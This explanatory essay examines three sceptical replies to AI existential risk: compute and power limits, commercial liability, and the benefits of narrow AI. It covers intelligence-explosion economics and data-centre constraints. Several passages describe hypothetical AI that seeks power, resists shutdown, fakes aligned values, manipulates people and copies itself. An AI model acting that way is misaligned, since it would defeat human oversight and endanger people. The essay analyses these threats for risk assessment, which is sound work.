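# Three arguments against existential risk from AI: engineering limits, commercial liability and the benefits of narrow AI

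## The case for existential risk and the three replies to it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its own future. Philosophers have written about it for years, notably Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI researchers, executives and politicians now argue about it in public. Definitions of the term vary. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in counting anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential as an existential catastrophe, including an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, prefer to reserve the term for extinction, because most of the current discussion is about that. The wider meaning seems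 more useful, because in many of the feared scenarios people survive but can no longer decide anything important.

Narrow AI does one task or works in one field, such as reading mammograms or forecasting storms. General AI can do most kinds of intellectual work, though not necessarily better than people. Superintelligence, a term Bostrom popularized, is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The worry about human survival mostly concerns general AI that has passed human ability or is about to.

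Three of the sceptics' many replies don't depend on a theory of what a machine could want, and evidence about power stations, lawsuits and hospital trials bears directly on them. The first is that shortages of computing power, electricity and know-how will slow AI down. The second is that customers, courts and insurers will force companies to make it safe. The third is that narrow AI does so much good that its benefits outweigh the danger.

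### Why the dispute revived in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Coxon thought the companies' safety work inadequate given the competitive pressure on them, but did not call it fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above one in ten, and said the company did not yet have a plan for superintelligence. Researchers had quit with such warnings before, but Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks this one spread because the stakes had visibly risen: OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform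 Hugging Face, and the company had announced a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, soon objected that the industry had set the terms of the debate, while other critics called the warnings a marketing ploy. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answered that experts with no company ties are just as worried, and that the executives were saying the same things before they had companies. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who had traded open letters with Alexander, was still arguing the sceptical case in late November.

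### The argument in premises

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has done more than most to write the argument down in a form that people can check. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) outlines the argument, based on many conversations with people who believe it, and then lists its gaps. Grace is also the main author of a later version, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* (2024). With some additions from Carlsmith, the argument is as follows.

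1. People will build AI that is at least as capable as any human at nearly every task and much better at some, and they will do it fairly soon.
2. Some of this AI will pursue goals that its makers did not intend and that would be disastrous for people.
3. Its makers will deploy it anyway, or will fail to contain it.
4. It will gain enough power to get its way, and humanity will be unable to reverse the result.

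The conclusion is that AI will probably cause extinction, or something as bad, unless people make a special effort to prevent it. Grace's outline gives no date for superhuman AI beyond "at some point" and has no separate premise about deployment. Carlsmith adds a date (2070), the incentives to build and deploy AI, and the requirement that the loss of control be permanent.

AI Impacts first argues that goal-directed systems are worth more to customers than systems that need instructions at every step, because a customer can set an objective and leave the planning to the system. Training may also produce goal-directed systems unintentionally. Their goals would be bad, the argument goes, because nobody has a description of human values precise enough to give to a machine, or a reliable method for giving a machine any particular goal. Many different goals would also give a system reason to acquire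 money, knowledge and power and to avoid being switched off, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. An AI whose only objective was to raise a company's revenue might serve the company well for a while, then do serious harm once it had enough influence.

The deployment premise depends on a gap between how a system looks and what it would do. Carlsmith claims that AI which never seeks power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than AI which sometimes does so but still looks attractive enough to release. Unlike nuclear contamination or other ordinary industrial accidents, a power-seeking AI could try to spread and outwit the people containing it, and this difference matters a great deal to the argument.

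The last premise could come true quickly or slowly. In the quick version, AI that improves AI sets off an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress, and the resulting system overpowers people with technology they cannot match. In the slow version, AI systems accumulate wealth and influence over the years until people are no longer in control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk (2024)* describes another, "accumulative" path, in which AI gradually weakens economic and political institutions until some shock causes an irreversible collapse, without an AI takeover. The four premises do not cover this path, so refuting them would not rule it out.

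### What Grace finds missing

Grace takes the risk seriously but raises objections, and several of them reappear in the replies.

One objection is that "goal-directed" can describe, in some sense, both a thermostat and a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. The argument depends on systems closer to the second, but buyers may prefer something milder, since a system that pursues its objective by any available means is hard to use safely. Another objection is that imperfect training need not be fatal, since people's values also differ and most of those differences are survivable. Grace points to image generators, which learned what faces look like well enough that they almost never leave out the nose. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a missing nose is easy to see, while Grace concedes that a system that understood its situation might pretend to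 have the desired values, and its real ones could then be almost anything.

Grace also doubts that intelligence brings power so directly. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. An AI somewhat cleverer than any person would still be far less powerful than a society. This seems right about a single system but much less reassuring about a million copies, and Grace allows that the total quantity of AI labour is what counts. Finally, the argument for AI risk appears to apply to corporations too, which pursue goals that diverge from human welfare and can do things no individual can, yet have not ended the world. Perhaps corporations are safe because they consist of people. If so, that should be an explicit part of the argument.

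In an August 2022 essay, Grace concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. In one of the reassuring futures the essay describes, demand is mostly for systems that transform an input and do nothing else. That future looks less plausible now that companies run agents like those that got into Hugging Face.

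### Which premise each reply disputes

People who cite engineering limits dispute premise 1, usually the word "soon" and sometimes the claim that superhuman AI will exist at all. Grace notes that technology already helps to improve technology without any explosion, so showing that AI can help build better AI is not enough without evidence of how fast the feedback loop runs. Some tasks may also leave little room for improvement. More intelligence will not help anyone win more games of noughts and crosses, and it may not help them predict the weather much further ahead. If these critics are right, the quick version of premise 4 also loses most of its support. The slow version still stands, as does the AI Impacts outline, which does not specify a date. Carlsmith likewise says that the main arguments do not require the systems to appear within any particular period.

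The liability reply disputes premise 3. It holds that a company knows beforehand that releasing a dangerous system will lose it its customers, then its insurance, and then a lawsuit. The AI Impacts version of the argument assumes that nobody takes special action against the risk, but a defender of markets could fairly answer that ordinary commercial caution is not special action and belongs in the default. Grace similarly argues that employers will hesitate to hand work to systems whose values they cannot verify, even when those systems perform well. But Grace adds that the market would probably still settle on more autonomy than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people outside the transaction, a problem central to the economics of liability.

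Defenders of the narrow AI argument can accept every premise of the case for existential risk but reject the policy people usually draw from it, which is to slow, restrict or stop the development of advanced AI. The premises do not establish that policy without a further claim about what would be lost through restraint. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) helps separate objections to the premises from objections to the policy. It gives a shorter argument for existential risk: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. The paper classifies "survival stories", in which humanity lasts into the far future, by which of these claims turns out to be false. Engineering limits give one such story, and effective liability gives another. The benefits of narrow AI are a reason to accept some chance that humanity will not survive, rather than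 an explanation of how it would.

### Other sceptical arguments

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three more arguments that are common in the press. According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation, and serves AI companies' interests. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of this. California's governor, for instance, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, while the argument implies the opposite. Even if talk of extinction did distract from present harms, that would not make the danger of extinction any smaller.

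According to the argument from human frailty, AI becomes dangerous only through human carelessness, folly or malice, so work on those ordinary failings makes special work on AI takeover unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every bad decision about technology counts as frailty, the claim is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to do. They add that under a narrower definition, separate groups of researchers could each act reasonably and still produce a disaster together.

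The checkpoints argument comes closest to the engineering and liability replies. In this argument, humanity would have to pass several decision points before a superintelligence could threaten it, and could stop at any of them. Pinker's version, about a hypothetical doomsday computer, was "don't build one". Other writers add that AI would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy ran without them. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could manipulate people, break into computer networks and copy itself before anyone reached the off switch. Much of this follows from defining a superintelligence as better than people at planning and persuasion. The answer is weaker for a system only moderately more capable than people, for which physical dependence might be a real constraint. On the checkpoint before superintelligence exists, Swoboda and colleagues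 note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023. That evidence is now somewhat dated, since Alexander notes that by October 2026 the companies were themselves suggesting that developers coordinate to slow down.

### Small, distant, or worth taking

Arguments against existential risk often conflate three claims that would justify different decisions. A risk is small if the catastrophe is unlikely ever to happen. It is distant if the catastrophe would not happen for a long time. It is worth taking if the expected gains exceed the expected losses, which can be true even of a fairly large risk if the gains are large enough.

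Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four premises has a 60 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 percent. If liability law cut the chance of a reckless deployment from 60 to 30 percent, the total would halve to about 6.5 percent. A shortage of electricity that held AI back for twenty years would not change the total unless people used the time to reduce the risk. If they improved training methods enough to cut the chance of disastrous goals to 40 percent, the total would fall to about 9 percent. The delay would also have some value in itself, since people alive now would get twenty more years.

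Whether a 13 percent risk is too high depends on what is at stake. Let B be the gain from building the system if all goes well and L the loss if it goes wrong, both measured against not building it. Building is worthwhile when (1 − p) × B is greater than p × L, where p is the chance of catastrophe. This is true when p is below B / (B + L), the break-even probability. If the loss is nine times the gain, the break-even probability is 10 percent, so a 13 percent risk is too high and a 6.5 percent risk is acceptable. B should include only what the risky system adds beyond the benefits narrow AI could deliver by itself, and much of the third reply depends on how many of those benefits there are.

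Each reply therefore raises two questions. The first is how far the probability would fall, or whether the decision would change, if all the reply's facts were true. The second is how well supported those facts are. An argument can do well on one question and badly on the other. Careful measurements of a chip shortage matter little if the shortage delays AI by only a few months. A proof that superhuman AI is impossible would end the debate, but nobody has one. The effect on the decision also depends on the initial risk estimate. In the example above, halving a risk of 13 percent reverses the decision, but halving a risk of 40 percent does not.

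The second question may be answerable. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and compared optimists with pessimists about existential risk. About 40 percent of their underlying disagreements were about what causes what, 26 percent were about forecasts, and only 11 percent were about values. Guests on one podcast are not a representative sample, and they used the three replies unequally. Ten speakers saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, four relied on human oversight and safeguards, and one argued for keeping to narrow AI. But if the disagreement is mostly about causes and forecasts, evidence should be able to change people's minds, and the easiest forecast to measure is whether AI can speed up its own development when computing power is scarce.

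## Economic models: can a shortage of computing power stop AI from improving AI?

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in the mid-1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better than people at every intellectual activity could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Economists have since modeled this feedback loop and found that it produces an explosion only under certain conditions.

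Let A stand for the quality of AI algorithms, meaning how much a system can do with a given amount of computing. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the equation that most recent models share:

dA/dt = k × A^m

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A improves, k is a constant, and m measures how strongly present ability feeds back into progress. If m is 1, A grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If m is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. If m is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and mathematically A reaches infinity on a particular date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to literally become infinite. The dispute is over how long a real process could follow such a curve before something stopped it.

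In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a more modest term, self-sustaining acceleration, for AI progress that keeps speeding up without extra people or chips. They note that even full automation of AI research would not guarantee it. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he overlooked two obstacles. New ideas may become harder to find, and the loop may run short of an input other than intelligence.

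### Researchers queuing for the same machines

The most discussed shortage is of chips. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to test it by training models. If a company acquired a million artificial researchers but no more chips, most of them would spend their time waiting to run experiments.

How much the queue matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments, for instance by picking better ones or designing smaller ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is roughly the percentage by which a cost-conscious company changes its ratio of one input to another when their relative price changes by one percent. The usual formula for research effort is the constant-elasticity production function:

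F = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is compute (the amount of calculation available for experiments), and L is thinking labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour, and ρ is σ in a more convenient form. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a). When σ is below 1, compute and labour are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can do, and when σ is above 1, they are substitutes.

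If K is fixed at 1, the two inputs have equal weight (a = ½), and L starts at 1, then F also starts at 1. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula reduces to F = 1/(½ + ½/L). As L grows without limit, the labour term shrinks towards zero and F approaches 2, so unlimited researchers can at most double research effort. With σ = 0.8, ρ is −¼ and F approaches (½)^(−4), which is 16. When σ is 1 or more, the labour term no longer shrinks and F has no ceiling.

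| σ | F with 100 times the labour | F with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | about 250,000 | none |

The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1, reaching 512 at σ = 0.9. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that with ρ = −0.2 (σ of about 0.83), an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. It also quotes the research group Epoch AI, which raised the compute objection but knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research. Anyone making the objection therefore needs to say how far σ is below 1, because inputs that count as complements can allow anything from a doubling to a several-hundredfold acceleration.

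There is some reason to doubt the lowest values of σ. The formula is symmetrical in labor and computing power, so at σ = 0.5 and equal weights, giving a fixed staff unlimited chips would also only double research effort. Someone who had applied those numbers to the AI laboratories of 2012 would have expected very little benefit from the enormous growth in computing power that followed. Perhaps σ changes with the scale of research, so that no single value can describe both the past decade and a future with millions of artificial researchers. The amount of computing power, K, will not stay fixed for long either, and doubling it doubles the ceiling on research effort.

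### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use more compute per employee, and the size of the shift reveals σ:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/c) + a constant

where w is the wage, c is the price of a unit of compute and ln is the natural logarithm.

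Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They took headcounts from the business database PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from financial statements where those existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. Their weakest figure is research compute, which they estimated from one press report that OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was a third of its spending on training compute. They applied that ratio to every company in every year.

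In the baseline specification, K is the quantity of research compute. The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes and that research effort has no ceiling. In the second specification, K is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, which Whitfill and Wu calculated by dividing research compute by training compute. This gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, researchers and experiments would be perfect complements, and extra researchers would contribute nothing without extra experiments.

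The two estimates point in opposite directions because they use different prices for the same purchases. The baseline specification uses the price of compute relative to researchers. That price fell sharply over the decade, and companies bought far more compute per employee, so they appear to switch readily to the cheaper input. The second specification uses the price of an experiment near the size of the largest models. Those models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so such experiments became more expensive relative to researchers. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, so in this specification they appear unable to do without them.

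It's not obvious which specification to believe. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the baseline, but they note that if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely. The second specification assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute. As a result, the number of frontier experiments never varies, and the same series appears on both sides of the regression, which builds in part of the close fit. Whitfill and Wu concede that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90 percent to experiments. An error of the same size every year would not affect σ, but a discrepancy this large makes it harder to trust that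 the ratio was constant.

Most of the robustness checks show the same split. The estimates are 2.30 and −0.01 with only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, and 1.49 and −0.77 with only observations from 2020 onwards. One check seems more important than Whitfill and Wu suggest. When they calculated compute prices differently, the baseline estimate fell to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 means the inputs are complements, which implies a ceiling. With equal weights, that ceiling would be around 300-fold, which is too high to offer much reassurance.

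Data from four companies over one decade cannot settle the matter. Most of the variation comes from a trend they all shared, the growth of training runs, and a company's use of compute may affect wages as well as respond to them. The labour in the data was also almost entirely human, so the data don't show what σ would be if AI systems did the thinking and their number grew a millionfold. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, think the whole debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize. The best remedy would be an experiment in which an AI company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but this is expensive. As a cheap substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more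 progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### When better algorithms pay for more research

The elasticity matters so much because of where it sits in the loop. Whitfill and Wu write the improvement of algorithms as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

where θ is a constant and λ, at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent φ captures how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress. When φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. Once AI systems can replace human researchers, L grows along with A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more copies.

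If σ is above 1, F eventually grows in proportion to A, and the right-hand side becomes a constant times A^(φ + λ). An explosion then requires φ + λ to be greater than 1. If σ is below 1, F stops growing when it hits its ceiling, so an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. But if φ exceeded 1, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

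An obvious reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a test model needs half as much compute to train, the same chips can run twice as many tests. Effective compute and labour then rise together, so neither limits the other, and the condition returns to φ + λ > 1 even when σ is low. This reply works if small experiments are good enough, but fails if researchers have to test their ideas at close to the size of the newest models. In that case, an efficiency gain makes those models bigger in the same proportion as it increases effective research compute, so the number of full-sized tests does not change.

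Much of the compute objection depends on how well small experiments predict what happens in large models. Researchers already extrapolate from small runs to some extent. AI systems that did this better than people would get more useful experiments from each chip, so a shortage of computing power would limit progress less.

### Harder ideas and more researchers

The philosopher David Thorstad would expect AI self-improvement to slow down even if computing power were not a bottleneck. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest take longer and longer to catch. Drug companies produced more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell 18-fold between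 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so handing the work to AI will not remove it. Even a mild decline in research productivity would slow progress substantially when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

Thorstad also warns about bottlenecks in general. Speeding up nine-tenths of a process can make the whole at most ten times faster. The prediction that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people is extraordinary, so Thorstad thinks its advocates bear the burden of proof and have not met it.

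Defenders of the explosion can grant that ideas get harder to find and still argue that the supply of researchers may grow faster than the difficulty does. In Thorstad's semiconductor example, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling throughout those decades because the industry added people and money faster than research productivity fell. Thorstad calls that unsustainable, and with human researchers it probably is. With artificial researchers, each improvement in efficiency adds to the research workforce without any new hiring. The outcome then depends on the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which is the number of times the efficiency of AI doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If the ratio is above 1, each round of progress adds more than enough research input to produce the next.

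Several groups have estimated this ratio, with results both above and below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, all with wide ranges. The evidence seems too weak to settle the question.

Another of Thorstad's arguments is less convincing. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, which Thorstad takes as a sign that intelligence grows much more slowly than its inputs. But Elo ratings, the standard measure of skill in chess, are logarithmic. Ord points out that the same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether the gains are linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale, and there is no agreed scale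 for intelligence.

Thorstad's case is strongest against an intelligence explosion that continues through many orders of magnitude. It is weaker against a shorter burst of improvement, and Thorstad accepts that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. The argument for existential risk requires only AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, not AI as far above people as people are above mice, which is the kind of comparison Thorstad's opponents have made.

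### Two kinds of progress

In the models so far, enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of compute.

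Research needs all of its tasks, so the ones that only people can do hold back the rest. At Tadepalli's preferred elasticity between tasks, 0.61, the formula implies that if AI could do half of them, unlimited AI labour would raise research effort about sixfold. If it could do 90 percent, the limit would be about 370-fold. To keep speeding up research, AI would have to take on new tasks as well as become more efficient. Efficiency gains alone eventually run into this limit, and taking on tasks without them spreads a fixed stock of chips more and more thinly.

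A self-sustaining acceleration with fixed chips and staff therefore requires both:

λ × η > 1 − φ (efficiency)

λ × μ > (1 − σ) × (1 − φ) (capability)

When the general level of AI technology rises by one percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of human-only tasks falls by μ percent. σ is now the elasticity between tasks. In words, each doubling of cumulative research must more than double both the efficiency of AI and the limit that the human-only tasks impose.

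Tadepalli estimated both from recent trends. For efficiency, each doubling of research brings an estimated 1.07 doublings, barely enough, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, the figure is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The capability estimate relies on the growing length of tasks that AI systems can complete and on an assumption about how research work divides between short and long tasks. Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from the plausible ranges.

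Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The warning matters here because the model counts only the compute that runs the artificial researchers, not the compute their experiments would need. The result therefore doesn't test the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure, and including that bottleneck could only make an acceleration harder. But the model also leaves out AI with better judgement than any human researcher about which directions to pursue, which could make an acceleration easier. Tadepalli is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the weaker of the two, as it was in 80 percent of the simulations.

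Cunningham and colleagues asked instead whether the loop already sustains itself. They calculated that it would if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many tests, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate the gain per point since early 2025 at 9 percent. This estimate is based on Anthropic engineers' own estimate that AI had made them four times as productive, which is probably too high. So the loop was still below the threshold, though Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger.

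They also describe how a shortage of training compute, as distinct from compute for experiments, could hold back progress. Past improvements in algorithms have mostly raised capability in very large training runs. In an extreme version, capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing, and capability stays at T squared until more chips arrive. But perhaps researchers found algorithms suited to huge training runs because they expected to be able to do such runs. With a fixed stock of chips, they or the AI systems that succeed them would have good reason to look for a different kind of algorithm.

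### How fast, and how far

Even with plentiful chips, each round of improvement takes time, because people or AI systems have to design, train and test a system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls this time the generation time and shows that A cannot reach infinity by any finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, no matter how large the gain from each round. Growth can still be faster than exponential. Ord expects a period of rising growth rates while machines take over people's work, followed by fast but steady exponential growth and then a plateau.

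Slow testing also limited progress in a simulation by Luuk (2026), reported in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. A searcher that always picked the best available experiment needed about 900 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, and about 9 when each took one. Luuk accepts that this limit is weaker in purely digital work. Much AI research is purely digital, although large training runs are slow.

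All these limits apply to the speed of progress, so AI could still eventually reach any level. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, if λ is 1, multiplying research effort by some number divides the time needed to reach any given A by the same number. Suppose that human researchers alone would take twenty years to build AI capable of overpowering humanity. Under a ceiling of 2, artificial researchers could cut that to ten years at best, and under a ceiling of 16, to fifteen months. A low elasticity therefore makes the takeover that some people fear within days or weeks of the first automated researcher much less plausible, but the dangerous system would still arrive earlier than it would have without AI's help.

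A plateau is no more reliable as a protection. Ord lists several things that could cause one, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data, and thinks that an explosion might stop well short of the best intelligence physically possible. But nothing in the models suggests that it would stop short of a dangerous level. A slower rise would not be safe in itself either. Ord worries that automated AI research would probably speed up the development of capabilities more than it speeds up safety research or society's ability to respond, and that a single misaligned system could corrupt all its successors. The second danger does not depend on an explosion, because a system that helps to build the next one could corrupt it at any pace of progress.

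## Measurements of power, chips and construction

Most of these economic models hold the stock of chips fixed, but companies are adding to it very quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Sceptics reply that this growth cannot last because it requires chips, power stations and buildings, which nobody can keep multiplying at that rate.

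The sceptics are right that growth will slow in the long run. Growing fivefold a year for five years means an increase of more than 3,000 times. Few technologies have grown nearly as fast. In their fastest years, mobile phone use doubled annually and genome sequencing grew 3.3-fold. But the sceptics also need to show that growth will slow soon, and by enough to delay dangerous AI significantly.

### What Epoch AI forecast in 2024

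In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year, its estimate of the rate at the time. It considered electricity, chips, training data and communication delay separately, using projections for 2030 to calculate the largest training run each would allow. It assumed that a run lasts two to nine months and that one company can get 10 to 40 percent of the available chips and networked power.

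| Constraint | Supply projected for 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across a US network of sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delay | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

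A gigawatt is enough power for roughly a million American homes. The H100 was the leading AI chip of 2024, and a token is a word or part of one. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, an increase about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Power would be the first resource to run short, followed by chips.

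The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW). A later forecast by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute gave a range of 4 to 16 GW for the largest runs of 2030.

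These forecasts covered what would be technically possible, not what companies would choose to pay for, and their ranges are very wide. The largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. At fourfold growth per year, another 400-fold increase would take a little over four years, so growth was on track to match the forecast at that point. Companies now publish little about individual runs, and the better evidence since then concerns their available power and chips.

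### Electricity and the queue for the grid

The United States has about 1,200 GW of generating capacity, and a 6 GW training run would use a small part of it. The difficulty is getting that much power to one place on time. The energy and business researchers interviewed for Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* mostly describe local shortages, with AI campuses going up faster than utilities can build transmission lines and substations. Requests to connect more than 200 MW to the US grid have taken over 55 months to process.

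To get around the queue for grid connections, some companies generate their own power at first and connect later, while others take over former cryptocurrency mines, which already have large connections. The grid also has a good deal of spare capacity most of the time, because utilities build for peak demand and peaks are rare. One estimate is that the US grid could supply another 76 GW to data centres that agreed to cut their use for about 22 hours a year.

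So far, limits on power have not stopped AI data centres from growing. The record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, because chips are improving too. The largest data centre in November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), was a campus in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Its capacity was about 1,037 MW, compared with the 800 MW or so that San Diego uses on average. Gigawatt campuses were still at the planning stage in 2024.

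The sites now under construction suggest a slower pace. The largest, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 GW in the second quarter of 2028, while doubling every ten months would produce about 3.6 GW by then. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so construction has probably already begun on most sites that will be running in mid-2028. Epoch AI bases these estimates on satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and expects about 80 percent of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Nearly all the public measurements come from Epoch AI, so they are difficult to check independently.

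### Spreading one training run across many sites

A company that cannot get 10 GW in one place could link smaller sites if communication between them is fast enough. In each step of training, the chips process a batch of text and calculate how to adjust the model, and they need the combined adjustment before they can start the next step. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they bring little further benefit. A very large model therefore needs many steps in sequence, and a delay in each one adds up.

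Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The run has 1.8 million steps over 100 days, so each step takes about 4.8 seconds. A signal takes 0.024 seconds to travel round the network. Exchanging the adjustments to a model's 72 trillion parameters would bring the communication time per step to about 0.22 seconds, over links with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even if all calculation stopped during the exchange, the run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres.

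Nobody has trained a model across several sites at 10 GW, but Google has trained models across several campuses, and Nvidia has tested the method between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Companies still prefer single campuses, which are simpler to run and less likely to break down. The calculation nonetheless weakens the electricity argument considerably, because a company would need twenty-odd sites of 300 to 800 MW instead of a single 10 GW site, and sites of that smaller size already exist.

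### Chips

Chip manufacturing seems to be the more serious limit. In 2024 the scarcest parts of the process were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which combines memory and processors in one unit. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

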